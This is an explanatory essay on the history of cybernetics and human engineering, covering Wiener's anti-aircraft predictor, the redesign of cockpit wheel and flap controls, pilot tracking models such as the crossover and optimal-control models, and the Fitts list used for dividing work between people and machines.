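# Cybernetics and human-machine design: what early man-machine engineering assumed about human operators

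## How guns, radar and aircraft made the human operator a design problem

Cybernetics and human engineering grew out of military research during the Second World War. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Human engineering is the design of machines to suit their users' abilities. Researchers in both fields studied the human operator, the person who controls or watches a machine as part of a working system. They called people and equipment designed as one unit a man-machine system.

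Cybernetics starts from feedback, in which a person or device measures the result of an action and uses the measurement to correct the next one. In *Cybernetics* (1948), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the example of reaching for a pencil. People don't consciously choose which muscles to contract when they do this. Their eyes and their sense of the hand's position register how far the hand still has to go, and the arm moves to reduce that distance until none remains. Wiener coined the field's name from the Greek word for steersman and applied it to all of "control and communication theory, whether in the machine or in the animal".

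In *Lectures on Men and Machines*, a course for naval officers at Annapolis, Chapanis, Garner and colleagues (1947) admitted that they had no precise definition of human engineering. They settled for a science of people as workers of machines and of machines as "things that man must work". They gave a good explanation of why the field had appeared just then. Anyone can do a simple task in almost any way, so the designer of a simple machine can ignore the user. With complicated equipment, the human operator "stands out because of his limitations". A radar set does a great deal in a fraction of a second, while the simplest human reaction takes about a fifth of a second. Early radar operators had to pick out a small blip from a line of random flicker. A gun that one man used to aim now needed three men at the radar, for bearing, range and elevation, and they had to work together.

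### The anti-aircraft predictor

By 1940 an aeroplane flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of the shells fired at it. The historian Peter Galison, interviewed in Najafi and Galison's *The Ontology of the Enemy* (2003), put a shell's flight at up to twenty seconds, so the gunner had to aim at where the aircraft would be when the shell arrived. Late in 1940 Wiener took on the problem for the National Defense Research Committee, the American government's body for weapons research, and hired the engineer Julian Bigelow to help build a predicting machine.

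The project assumed that a pilot's flight path would have regularities a machine could exploit. Wiener granted that a pilot who could dodge as freely as a good poker player bluffs would be very hard to hit, but he thought real pilots had much less freedom. Too sharp a turn makes the pilot black out and may break up the aircraft. Moving the control surfaces changes the acceleration first and the position only some time later. A frightened man also tends to do what he has been drilled to do.

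Wiener and Bigelow's first circuits followed smooth curves very well and broke into violent oscillation whenever the curve had a corner. The better they made the prediction of smooth paths, the worse this became. So they turned to statistics. In simplified form, let f(t) be one coordinate of the aircraft's position at time t, and let h be the time the shell needs to arrive. The machine predicts f(t + h) by a weighted sum of past positions:

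p(t) = ∫ k(s) f(t − s) ds, for s from 0 to infinity

The designer chooses the weights k(s) that minimize the average squared prediction error, [f(t + h) − p(t)]². Expanding the square gives an expression that depends on the flight path only through averages of the product f(t) · f(t + s). These averages make up the autocorrelation, which measures how closely the position at one moment is related to the position s seconds later. The designer can then use the calculus of variations to find the best weights from the autocorrelation.

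This calculation does not include the pilot's intentions. Galison remarked that a rocking motion counts the same whether it comes from a gust of wind, a badly designed aircraft or the pilot's own hand. Wiener wanted to treat the man on the ground similarly. People still aimed most guns, and engineers had to know their characteristics "in order to incorporate them mathematically into the machines they control". In 1942 he and Bigelow toured military sites and laboratories to gather data on human operators, then prepared an experiment in which a person would track a spot of light moving randomly across a wall.

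*Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996) uses the committee's files to trace the project to its end. At a demonstration in July 1942, George Stibitz, who supervised the work for the committee, felt that the machine was reading his mind. Warren Weaver, head of the fire-control section, wondered "whether this is a useful miracle or a useless miracle". The mathematics assumed a very long record of the target's past, but a gun crew could track an aircraft for only a few seconds before it had to fire. Squared error was also the wrong measure, because a shell that bursts more than about ten metres from its target does no harm, so there is no sense in turning a wide miss into a narrower one.

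Wiener's predictor did only marginally better on recorded flights than a far simpler design by Hendrik Bode of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Wiener objected that the comparison used just two flight paths and that a fair test would need ten or a hundred, which seems reasonable. The committee still ended the contract in January 1943. It had spent a little over $30,000 on Wiener's work, less than a third of one per cent of its fire-control budget.

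Galison reports that data from one pilot did not predict another pilot's flying very well, so any regularity the machine had found was specific to one person on one run. Bigelow lost faith in the method after watching human operators. Their performance was subtle and non-linear, meaning that their responses were not simply proportional to what they saw.

Wiener drew a much larger conclusion, that feedback governs at least some voluntary action. He and Bigelow had asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness makes a patient who reaches for a pencil overshoot, swing back and overshoot again. Rosenblueth at once named purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. A ship's steering engine overshoots in the same way when its corrections are too abrupt. Wiener called this a "most significant confirmation" of his idea. The parallel is striking, but a shared fault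 is thin evidence that the brain and the steering engine work alike in other respects. The three men then published *Behavior, purpose and teleology* (1943), which proposed studying any object, living or not, through its output and the relation of that output to its input. Wiener published *Cybernetics* in 1948, and in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he warned against the selfish exploitation of the machines he had helped to make possible.

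Historians disagree about where the idea of the human operator as a feedback device came from. Galison argued in 1994, and again in the interview, that it began with a picture of the enemy as a cold, calculating opponent hidden inside a machine, whom the gunner could know only through the aircraft's movements. Wiener described the enemy pilot as a feedback device, then his own side's gunner, and then people in general. Mindell, in his dissertation and the 2002 book based on it, traces the idea to older traditions of control engineering. He quotes a letter of May 1941 in which Harold Hazen, an MIT engineer, urged Weaver to study "the human being as a servo", that is, as a self-correcting mechanism. Wiener first mentioned the human operator as a feedback element about a year later, and he rarely cited the engineers who had preceded him. Haigh (2003), reviewing Mindell's book, went further and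 suggested that historians might treat cybernetics as "an intellectual marketing tool and cultural phenomenon". The dates favour Mindell on who had the idea first, but they count less against Galison's account of why Wiener carried it so far. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, also sees the generalisation as the founding step, since engineers had used feedback in steam-engine governors since the nineteenth century. Galison himself says that thousands of engineers came out of the war familiar with feedback systems.

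### The wheel and flap controls

In 1943 the US Army Air Forces asked Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, to find out why pilots kept retracting their wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps, the hinged surfaces on the wing that slow an aircraft for landing. The aircraft would drop onto its belly on the runway, and the accident report would blame pilot error. Roscoe (1997) recounts the case in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*. The mistake was frequent in the P-47, B-17 and B-25, where the wheel and flap controls sat side by side and in most cases were identical switches or nearly identical levers. In the C-47, the two controls were apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake.

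Chapanis concluded that the cockpit's design caused the errors. During the war, mechanics fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the end of the flap control, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. Pilots of the modified aircraft stopped retracting their wheels on the ground, and after the war manufacturers around the world adopted the shapes as a standard.

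Roscoe wrote largely from recollection and gives no accident counts, so his "never" and "stopped" call for some caution. His reasoning is still sound, because the C-47 served as an unplanned comparison group. Its pilots belonged to the same air force, and the difference was how its controls were arranged. If carelessness had caused the mistake, C-47 crews should have made it too.

In 1947, Chapanis and his fellow lecturers described the change of attitude behind the remedy. They traced human engineering to three older lines of work. Time-and-motion engineers, who had studied factory labour since the 1880s, took the machine as fixed and looked for the best way to work it. Frank Gilbreth went somewhat further by giving bricklayers an adjustable scaffold with a shelf for bricks and mortar. This and similar changes raised their output from 120 bricks an hour to 350. Personnel psychologists also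 left the machine alone and looked for the best person to operate it. Experimental psychologists measured what an average person can see, hear and do, and their results allowed designers to start from the person and alter the machine. The lecturers also argued that an air force with few aircraft can choose exceptional pilots to fit them, but one that needs many pilots has to build aircraft that ordinary people can fly.

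### The laboratories and their sponsors

Most of the groups that carried this work into the 1960s began in wartime. Frederic Bartlett's psychologists at Cambridge took up the design of aircraft and tank equipment in 1939. Their group became the Applied Psychology Unit and studied manual control and the long watches of radar operators. The Army Air Forces set up a Psychology Branch under Paul Fitts at Wright Field in August 1945. At the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, the psychologist Franklin Taylor worked with an engineer, Henry Birmingham. Roscoe recalls that psychologists had to learn some electrical engineering to follow their 1954 report. Former military psychologists opened university laboratories at Illinois, Johns Hopkins and Ohio State, and many of their students joined the aircraft companies of southern California.

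Defence budgets paid for much of this. The US Navy renewed one contract with the Illinois laboratory for twenty years in a row, and the Air Force also supported universities. The universities received civil aviation money too, through a committee of the National Research Council. In Britain, according to Chapanis's encyclopedia entry *Engineering Psychology*, the Medical Research Council sponsored the research in universities and the armed services. The field gained two journals, *Ergonomics* in 1957 and *Human Factors* in 1958, and in the later 1960s NASA and a group of universities held an annual conference on manual control. The field was never large, however. Chapanis counted 360 members in the American society of engineering psychologists in 1965, and barely a thousand people anywhere whose main work was studying people and machines.

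Sheridan's *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020) divides the period at 1955. Before then, researchers mostly ran experiments on displays and controls. Afterwards, they borrowed whole theories from engineering and applied them to the human operator. This borrowing had begun during the war, with work such as Arnold Tustin's 1944 equations for controlling guns.

### Two meanings of "controllable"

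To call a person a controllable system can mean two things, and the wartime researchers did not always keep them apart.

Treating the operator as a design problem can mean that he is a controller and that an engineer can describe him as one. E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories did this in a May 1942 memorandum on anti-aircraft tracking, which Mindell quotes. The operator's eye and brain detect the gap between the telescope's cross-hairs and the target. His muscles amplify that signal, and a handwheel and gears turn the telescope to close the gap. If the corrections arrive with the wrong timing, the tracking becomes jerky. Ferrell's account describes what the operator does and when the loop will fail, without requiring anyone to change the operator.

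It can also mean that an organisation controls the person by choosing whom to put at the machine, training them, and shaping the equipment so that they act as the system requires. This was by far the larger enterprise during the war. Most military psychologists worked on selecting and training aircrew. By Roscoe's figures, the Army Air Forces' psychology programme had about 1,450 people in the summer of 1945, while the Wright Field branch that studied equipment began with 56 people.

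The word "stability" passed from an engineering meaning to a psychological one. For Ferrell, an unstable system was one that oscillated. Psychologists working for the same committee wanted to know which sailors would become emotionally unstable under fire. They brought five British seamen to a laboratory in Virginia. Two had broken down in combat off Crete and three had stayed at their posts, and the researchers did not know which were which. They tried psychiatric interviews, inkblot tests, eye examinations and electric shocks, but could not identify the two. Five men are too few to prove that no test could have identified them, but the committee had no method it could use.

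Success at one of these tasks does not bring success at the other. A designer could use Ferrell's analysis to predict when a gunner's tracking would become jerky, but not whether the gunner would stay at the gun. Chapanis used a piece of rubber and a wedge to change what pilots did, and he needed no equation for the pilot. His new knobs helped pilots do what they already wanted to do, which was to raise the flaps and leave the wheels down, whereas the tests on the seamen were meant to serve the people who assigned sailors to guns.

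## The operator as part of a control loop, described by equations

Ferrell's wartime memorandum treated the gunner as one link in a loop of signals, so an engineer had to understand the gunner as well as the gun. Aircraft designers had come to think the same way. In 1940 the designer O. C. Koppen wrote that an aeroplane's controlled motion is "a combination of airplane and pilot characteristics", so designing one satisfactorily requires knowing something about both. McRuer and Krendel (1974) quote him in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, a review of three decades of work on the problem. Duane McRuer ran an engineering company in California, and Ezra Krendel was a professor of operations research. They had published on pilots together since 1957.

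An aircraft that flies steadily when the pilot lets go of the stick may begin to swing up and down when the pilot tries to hold its nose on a target, because each correction arrives a little late and the next one has to undo it. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the aircraft or the pilot. The swing comes from the combination, so a designer can foresee it only by describing the pilot and the aircraft together. Engineers analysed problems of this kind in the Douglas A4D-2 in 1957 and in the X-15 rocket aircraft in 1961.

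Before the war, designers mostly relied on trial and error in flight. McRuer and Krendel think the main obstacle to describing the pilot was the lack of a theory of feedback. By the early 1940s that theory existed, and gunnery had created a need for such a description.

### From the gun-layer to the simple amplifier

Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer at the British firm Metropolitan-Vickers, made the first measurements. According to *The Development of Control Engineering in Britain*, he was already lecturing in 1942 on the firm's methods for designing gun controls. In his tests a layer, the soldier who aims a gun, held a spring-loaded grip and tried to keep a simulated tank turret on a moving target. The grip's position set the turret's turning speed. Tustin recorded the grip's movement and the aiming error and looked for a rule connecting them. He hoped the rule would be roughly linear,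 because engineers could then describe the man with the same mathematics as an automatic gun-follower.

The rule was not linear, but Tustin found that a linear one came usefully close. The speed at which the layer moved the handle, h, depended on the error, e, and on how fast the error was changing, after a delay τ that matched what physiologists knew about nerve transmission:

dh/dt = a·e(t − τ) + b·e′(t − τ)

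Here a and b are constants and e′ is the rate of change of the error. Integrating both sides gives a handle position equal to b times the error plus a times the accumulated error. The layer pushed the handle in proportion to the error he saw, and slowly added more if the error persisted. Gaines (1969), in *Linear and Nonlinear Models of the Human Controller*, notes that Tustin knew about the jumps and "haphazard fluctuations" in his records and proposed the linear law only for the main part of the operator's behaviour. Engineers came to call that part the describing function and the rest the remnant, though both ideas were Tustin's.

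In two papers published in 1947 and 1948, Kenneth Craik, the Cambridge psychologist who headed the Applied Psychology Unit until his death in 1945, described the operator in tracking tasks as making separate corrections, about two a second. The operator sees an error, makes a quick movement planned as a whole, and cannot revise it until the result is visible. On this account, a smooth equation describes the average of a series of abrupt movements. The account also implies that a person who corrects twice a second cannot keep up by correction alone with a target that swings back and forth more than once a second.

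The evidence on Craik's idea is mixed. *Research on Human Controller Characteristics* (Sadoff, 1966), a NASA researcher's survey, describes a model by the engineer George Bekey in which the operator looks at the error at a fixed rate and extrapolates between looks. The model reproduced peaks in the frequencies of people's control movements that continuous models missed. However, Bekey used fast-moving targets, and a larger 1965 Air Force study with a range of targets and machines found no sign of sampling at a constant rate. Such sampling would also produce sharp spikes in the spectrum of the remnant, but McRuer and Krendel report a smooth spectrum. This is evidence against regular sampling, but much weaker evidence against corrections at irregular intervals. McRuer and Krendel also saw pulse-like movements when the machine was hard to control.

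In 1954, Birmingham and Taylor of the Naval Research Laboratory turned these findings into a design rule. To steer some machines accurately, an operator must mentally add up past errors or work out how fast the present error is changing. Because people do these calculations slowly and unevenly and electronic circuits do them well, Birmingham and Taylor wanted designers to build the calculations into the machine. The operator would then need to act only as a simple amplifier, pushing the stick in proportion to what the display shows.

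One way to spare the operator from judging speed is to "quicken" the display. Suppose the stick sets a vehicle's acceleration. A circuit adds T times the error's rate of change to the error e, so the operator sees e + T·e′. A large error that is shrinking fast then looks small, and the operator eases off in time. The drawback is that the display no longer shows the vehicle's actual position, which matters whenever the operator has to do anything besides null the error.

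### The crossover model

Birmingham and Taylor assumed that operators do best as amplifiers. McRuer and Krendel asked how the same person behaves with machines that allow the operator to act as an amplifier and with machines that don't. Their opening examples come from a laboratory tracking task, in which a person moves a control to keep a moving error at zero. A professional instructor pilot watched a screen that showed only the error and pressed a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. A target signal moved in a random-looking way. An analogue computer simulated the aircraft, and the experimenters changed how it responded to the stick.

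They wrote these responses as transfer functions, formulas that give a linear system's output for any input. In these formulas, 1/s stands for accumulating a signal over time, s for taking its rate of change, and e^(−τs) for a delay of τ seconds. A machine written K/s accumulates the stick's position, so the stick sets the machine's speed, roughly as a steering wheel sets the rate at which a car's heading changes. In a machine written K/s², the stick sets the acceleration, as in a spacecraft with its damping system switched off.

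With the K/s machine, the pilot's stick signal c looked like a copy of the error e, scaled by Kp and delayed by 0.14 seconds: c(t) = Kp·e(t − 0.14). This is Birmingham and Taylor's amplifier with a delay.

With the K/s² machine, the stick signal did not look much like the error. But when the experimenters integrated the stick signal over time, the result looked like the error delayed by 0.43 seconds. So the stick was following the error's rate of change: c(t) = Kp·e′(t − 0.43). Engineers call this supplying lead. The pilot acts on where the error is heading, which is necessary because this kind of vehicle keeps moving after the stick returns to the centre.

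McRuer and Krendel tried six machines in all.

| What the machine does | Formula | What the stick movement followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in proportion to the stick | K | accumulated error | 0.18 s |
| Changes speed with the stick | K/s | error | 0.14 s |
| Changes speed with the stick, after a lag | K/(s(s + 3)) | error and its rate of change | 0.16 s |
| Accelerates with the stick | K/s² | rate of change of error | 0.43 s |
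| Runs away from the centre if left alone | K/(s − 2) | error | 0.07 s |
| Runs away, and lags as well | K/((s + 3)(s − 1.5)) | error and its rate of change | 0.20 s |

The first row comes from a different, relatively untrained person. The experimenters found the delays by sliding one trace over another until the two matched. These are illustrations, and the averages from larger experiments came later.

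Anyone reading down the third column might conclude that the pilot follows no rule. The rule appears when the pilot's formula and the machine's formula are multiplied together, which gives the response of the two in series. For the K/s machine:

Kp·e^(−0.14s) × K/s = Kp·K·e^(−0.14s)/s

For the K/s² machine:

Kp·s·e^(−0.43s) × K/s² = Kp·K·e^(−0.43s)/s

The pilot's s cancels one of the machine's, and both products have the same form. The K machine works out the other way round, because there the person supplies the missing 1/s. The lagging machine fits too, since the pilot's lead cancels its lag. The two machines that run away give 1/(s − λ) in place of 1/s, where λ measures how fast they diverge, and for movements much quicker than λ the difference hardly matters. Writing ωc for the combined gain Kp·K, McRuer and Krendel arrive at the crossover model:

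(pilot) × (machine) ≈ ωc·e^(−τs)/s

Operator and machine together behave like one simple integrator with a delay, and the operator makes up whatever the machine lacks.

The name comes from the crossover frequency ωc, at which a signal comes out of the pilot and machine the same size as it went in. If the target swings at a frequency ω well below ωc, the loop is strong and the output follows closely, but if it swings much faster than ωc, the loop is too weak to help. Frequencies are in radians per second, and one radian per second is about one swing every six seconds.

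A high crossover frequency makes for accurate tracking. For slow targets the error is roughly ω/ωc of the target's movement. If the target's movement spreads evenly over all frequencies up to ωi, averaging the square of that fraction gives what McRuer and Krendel call the one-third law:

(mean squared error) / (mean squared target) ≈ ⅓·(ωi/ωc)²

With target movements at frequencies up to 0.5 rad/s and a crossover frequency ωc of 3 rad/s, the typical error is about 10 per cent of the typical target movement. The pilot can reduce this error by responding more strongly, which raises ωc, but the delay limits how far ωc can rise.

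### What the delay costs

Follow a wave of frequency ωc once round the loop. The integrator holds it back by a quarter of a cycle, or 90°. The delay holds it back by a further τωc radians, which is 57.3·τωc in degrees. If the total reaches 180°, each correction arrives upside down and feeds the error it should have removed, and the loop then oscillates by itself. The distance left before this happens is the phase margin:

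phase margin = 180° − 90° − 57.3·τωc = 90° − 57.3·τωc

At a crossover frequency of 3 rad/s, the pilot's 0.14-second delay with the K/s machine adds 24° of phase lag and leaves a phase margin of about 66°. The pilot could respond nearly four times as strongly before the loop began to oscillate. With the K/s² machine, the 0.43-second delay adds 74° and leaves about 16°, so a response 22 per cent stronger would make the loop oscillate. The recording for this machine shows an almost regular oscillation that is absent from the target.

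The pilot can restore the margin to 66° by responding more gently. With a delay of 0.43 seconds, ωc has to fall from 3 to just under 1 rad/s, and by the one-third law the typical error on the slow target above rises from 10 per cent to about 29 per cent. The pilot's skill and the target are the same in both cases. The loss comes entirely from the kind of response the machine requires, so a designer can predict it by calculation.

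Real pilots settle on a compromise. The 1965 Air Force study, which used spectral analysis instead of sliding traces, found an average crossover frequency of 4.75 rad/s and a delay of 0.18 seconds with a K/s machine, and 3.25 rad/s and 0.33 seconds with a K/s² machine. The simple formula gives margins of about 41° and 29° for these values. The gap is smaller than in the one-pilot example but in the same direction. The delay also shrinks somewhat when the target moves faster. McRuer and Krendel attribute this mainly to the pilot tensing the arm muscles, which makes the arm respond sooner.

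Supplying lead is tiring as well as slow. Test pilots rate an aircraft's handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, based largely on how much they have to compensate for its faults, and their ratings get worse as the aircraft requires more lead. Researchers also measured the delay directly by giving the operator a machine that ran away from the centre, then making it run away faster and faster until the operator lost control. If uncorrected, the error in such a machine grows about 2.7-fold every 1/λ seconds, and a person who responds in proportion to the error can control it only if their delay is shorter than 1/λ seconds. The value of λ at which control fails therefore gives an estimate of the delay. Laboratories used the test to study the effects of alcohol, amphetamine, fatigue and prolonged bed rest.

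### The remnant

So far the pilot has been a formula. The stick signal also contains something the formula misses:

c(t) = (linear response to the error) + n(t)

The remnant n(t) is what remains after the analyst fits the describing function, and it varies with the task. Sadoff reports that it grows as the target moves faster or the machine becomes harder to control, and McRuer and Krendel found more of it when the pilot had to supply lead.

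The remnant can ruin the measurement of the describing function. Suppose the target barely moves, so that nearly all of the error comes from the pilot's own unsteady hand. The machine, Yc, turns the stick signal into a movement, and the display shows that movement as an error of opposite sign: e = −Yc·c. An analyst who now divides the stick signal by the error gets c/e = −1/Yc. That is the machine's formula turned upside down, and the pilot has dropped out of it. McRuer and Krendel call this perhaps the most common pitfall in the field, and they recommend a target that moves enough to dominate the pilot's noise. (The theorist William Powers later read tracking data of this kind quite differently, starting from the person's own purposes.)

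Critics had distrusted the remnant from the start. They thought it lazy to put everything the theory could not explain into a noise term, and they expected a better non-linear equation to account for much of it. McRuer and Krendel reply that, in a single loop, most of the remnant is random moment-to-moment variation in the pilot's own gain and delay. The remnant has a smooth spectrum, grows with the error, and seems to arise before the signal reaches the muscles. If they are right, a non-linear equation would not account for most of it.

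This goes slightly beyond the data. A smooth spectrum rules out a regular clock and strong non-linearity, but it does not show that the variation has no cause. The aeronautical researcher I. A. M. Hall, whose 1963 results Gaines summarises, found that with the slowest and least damped aircraft the remnant contained "rather frantic switching" of the stick from one stop to the other. N. Diamantides had seen something similar in 1958 and thought the pilots were doing it to find out how the aircraft would respond; if so, the analysis would have treated their deliberate experiments as noise.

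### The operator as an optimal controller

The crossover model's rules for choosing the pilot's lead, gain and delay came from experiments. In the late 1960s, a group at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a research company in Massachusetts, tried instead to derive the pilot's behaviour from a single principle. In *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, Baron and Kleinman (1968) assume that a well-trained and well-motivated operator does nearly as well as the limits of human perception and reaction allow. Their colleague William Levison joined them on a fuller version of the model in 1970.

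They put all the human limits at the front. The operator sees what the display showed τ seconds ago, with random noise added:

y(t) = (displayed values at time t − τ) + v(t)

The noise v stands for everything imprecise about the person, including unsteady hands. From y the operator has to work out what the vehicle is doing. Baron and Kleinman give this job to a Kalman filter, a standard procedure that predicts the vehicle's next state, compares the prediction with the new observation, and corrects it by an amount that depends on how noisy the observation is. This yields an estimate of the vehicle's state τ seconds ago, and a predictor carries it forward to the present. Finally, the operator moves the controls in proportion to the estimate, with gains chosen to make a cost as small as possible. In the simplest case the cost is the average of

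q·(error)² + r·(control movement)²

where q and r say how much accuracy matters compared with effort.

The optimal control model extends more naturally than the crossover model to vehicles with several controls and instruments, because the mathematics is the same for one variable or ten. Baron and Kleinman used it to work out where a pilot should look, a question John Senders had already addressed with a model of people watching instruments. It makes the strong assumption that the operator knows how the vehicle behaves, because a Kalman filter needs a model of the vehicle to predict its next state. Baron and Kleinman cautioned that they were trying to match overt behaviour, not describe conscious thought.

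The evidence in the 1968 report is slight. Baron and Kleinman calculated the best way to divide attention between two tracking tasks and found that the results were broadly what one would expect of a person, but they did not compare them with measurements of people. They also admitted that it was unclear how to measure the noise. If the analyst may choose the weights q and r freely to suit each experiment, many kinds of behaviour will count as optimal for some choice of weights. The theory is testable only when the analyst fixes the weights and the noise in one task and uses them to predict behaviour in another.

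### Is the pilot too adaptable for an equation?

In a British report of 1930, W. L. Crowley and Sylvia Skan called a mathematical study of controlled flight "almost impossible on account of the adaptability of the pilot". They argued that a pilot who flew one machine by a certain rule would change the rule for the next, perhaps without knowing it, and that there were too many possible rules for a general analysis.

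They were right about the facts, since the pilot in McRuer and Krendel's examples changed his rule with nearly every machine. But the changes follow a pattern, which the crossover model describes. Crowley and Skan had looked for a law of the pilot alone and missed this pattern, which appears when the pilot and machine are treated as one system. If an engineer doubles the machine's gain, the practised pilot halves his own, and ωc stays the same. Training raises ωc until it levels off.

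Pilots' describing functions varied a good deal from run to run at low frequencies, where almost any reasonable behaviour keeps the aircraft steady, and individual pilots had a recognisable style there. The variation shrank to a narrow band near the crossover frequency, where a mistake would make the loop oscillate, and it almost vanished with machines that were unstable without control. The task seems to let pilots vary their behaviour where doing so is harmless. The crossover model is therefore partly a description of what successful control requires. A good automatic controller would have much the same form near crossover, and someone who could not achieve it would lose control of the aircraft and drop out of the data.

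Gaines, an engineer at the University of Essex, suggested that the operator's apparent adaptation might come from the method of analysis. His example is a switch that puts out +1 or −1 according to the sign of its input. Because its output is always the same size, an analyst who fits a linear formula to it will find a high gain when the input is small and a low gain when it is large. The switch will seem to adapt to its task even though its rule hasn't changed. Gaines adds that the machine filters out much of what a linear formula misses, so a formula can predict the performance of the whole loop well while accounting for only a small part of what the operator does.

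This is a good objection, but it does not explain the main result. If people worked like Gaines's switch, their measured gain should fall as the target's movements grew larger, but McRuer and Krendel cite two studies in which the describing function hardly changed over a wide range of movement sizes. A switch without memory also could not produce the change from accumulating the error with one machine to anticipating it with another, because a linear fit to such a switch gives only a gain. His second point is still valid, and it limits what we can infer about the person from a good fit to the loop.

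Hall's results help show where the linear description is safe to use. He varied the speed and damping of a simulated aircraft, asked experienced pilots to rate each version, and counted a pilot as linear if the remnant was less than 5 per cent of the stick signal. The versions that pilots rated good were the ones they flew linearly. The linear description is therefore more useful for improving a good aircraft than for predicting what will happen in a bad one.

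Chapanis, the psychologist who had worked on the wheel and flap controls, criticized models more generally in *Men, Machines and Models* (1961). He argued that a model is an analogy, and that people are tempted to apply it well beyond the cases they have tested. He thought they are also tempted to conclude, when a model and a person produce the same output, that both work in the same way. He complained that model builders too seldom checked their models against real people.

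The last criticism does not fit this field well. McRuer and Krendel list 19 sets of measurements, from Tustin's onward, with different sticks, wheels and pedals, and results from separate laboratories agree closely when the conditions are the same. They also describe revising their models whenever new results disagreed. Chapanis has the stronger case on the inference from output to mechanism, because many mechanisms could satisfy the same loop. McRuer and Krendel came close to conceding this. They proposed separate nerve channels to explain the extra delay that comes with lead, then recalled that nineteenth-century researchers had made similar guesses from reaction times and had often been wrong. They wrote that they could only hope not to repeat that history.

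### Where the equations hold

The best results come from a narrow setting in which the operator controls one thing, gives it full attention, and has practised until performance stops changing. The machine's behaviour stays constant. The target moves in a steady but random-looking way, so the operator cannot learn its path, and the display shows only the error. McRuer and Krendel add that their figures come from highly motivated men in comfortable conditions, so they are the best a designer can expect.

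A describing function also cannot cover the first few seconds after an autopilot fails or a control reverses, because it is an average that requires at least 5 to 10 seconds of steady behaviour. McRuer and Krendel used separate, makeshift models for those moments, and they said that nobody yet understood how pilots decide to switch from one way of flying to another.

The models are also less reliable when the operator has more than one task at a time. In 1966 Sadoff judged the single-loop models good enough for many engineering purposes but called those for several axes or loops fairly primitive. In one experiment he describes, Levison and Jerome Elkind gave people two tracking tasks at once. One machine needed lead and the other, when controlled alone, did not, but people supplied lead to both. An engineer who predicted their behavior by measuring each task separately and adding the results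 would have been wrong about the second task.

The models also left open whether the loop should include a person at all. In *The Human Operator in Control Systems*, Bekey (1969) thought that, outside some simple cases, engineers could not yet quantify how useful a person was compared with an automatic device.

McRuer and Krendel used equations to describe the pilot without treating the pilot as a mechanism. They call the pilot an "active, sophisticated, and knowledgeable system component" and reject the idea of a pilot who must somehow fit in as an afterthought. In their account, the pilot decides which signals to use and what counts as good enough, and is in control in every sense. Birmingham and Taylor, by contrast, wanted to leave the operator as little to work out as possible. Both pairs still give the designer much the same advice, because a machine that lets the pilot act as a simple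 amplifier is also the one that pilots find least tiring.

Engineers still use the crossover model to tune controls and displays, but researchers now treat it as a special case. In *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays*, Mulder, Pool and colleagues (2019) point out that the model holds only when the display shows the error alone, which they call the exception in human control. When people can see the target and the vehicle separately, as a driver sees the road and the car, they can respond to the target directly instead of waiting for an error, and they do so in many different ways. Krendel and McRuer had themselves distinguished this behaviour from error correction in 1960, along with a third kind in which the operator knows the manoeuvre so well that it hardly needs feedback. By 2019, Mulder and colleagues had two promising models of tracking with both signals in view, but no general one.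 They doubt that any formula with fixed coefficients will do, because a skilled operator learns how the target tends to move and changes strategy accordingly.

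## The operator as a component with known strengths and error rates

Engineers can use the equations of manual control to describe a person who is already in the loop, but not to decide whether a person should be there. Psychologists who worked on large systems had to face that question, because an air traffic centre or a missile submarine involves hundreds of jobs, and somebody has to assign each one to a person or a machine.

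Human factors specialists start with the system's purpose. To land aircraft safely, an air traffic system has to find each aircraft, decide which lands next, tell the pilots, and notice when two aircraft are getting too close. The specialists call these jobs functions. People can perform some of them, machines can perform others, and either could perform many. In what specialists call function allocation, the designer should compare people and machines on each function, using the best available evidence, and choose whichever serves the system better.

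There is a strong case for comparing people and machines openly, because designers choose between them whether or not they think about it. Fitts (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, pointed out that when designers decide to build a machine for a job, they have usually already decided that it will do the job better, faster or more reliably than a person. He and his co-authors complained that too many important decisions about man-machine systems had rested on "hunches, guesses, and opinions". Treating operators as components with known error rates is also fair to them, because an engineer who knows that practised people misread a certain dial once in a thousand readings has to plan for the misreading and can't blame it on carelessness.

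### The air traffic problem and the Fitts list

By 1950 American air traffic control struggled with heavy traffic. Aircraft from many places had to use the same runway, so controllers kept them apart by stacking them at different heights and moving them down one at a time. Delays occasionally reached several hours. Scheduling take-offs could not solve the problem because flight times were too hard to predict. During the Berlin Airlift, pilots who took off three or four minutes apart could not keep that spacing along the air corridors.

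The Air Navigation Development Board, a US government body, was planning a new system and paid for a study of its human side. Paul Fitts, who had moved from Wright Field to Ohio State University, led a group of ten psychologists that included Chapanis. They described four systems engineers might build. The first was fully automatic, with no operators. In the second, the equipment did everything and people stood by in case it failed. The third was largely automatic but left certain critical functions to people. In the fourth, controllers did most of the critical work, as they already did, but with much better displays and computers to help them.

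To help the Board choose, the group listed what people did better than the machines of the time and what those machines did better than people. This is the Fitts list:

| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
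| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The evidence behind these entries varies widely. For the senses, Fitts had physical measurements, such as the finding that the eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. Researchers had also measured speed. In one experiment, they blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then showed them the instrument panel, and the pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin a correction. For judgment, the group could only observe that an experienced controller handles a new emergency by drawing on similar ones, and that nobody had built a machine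 that could do this. They called judgment a "nebulous ability" and admitted that some of their statements were "little better than informed opinions".

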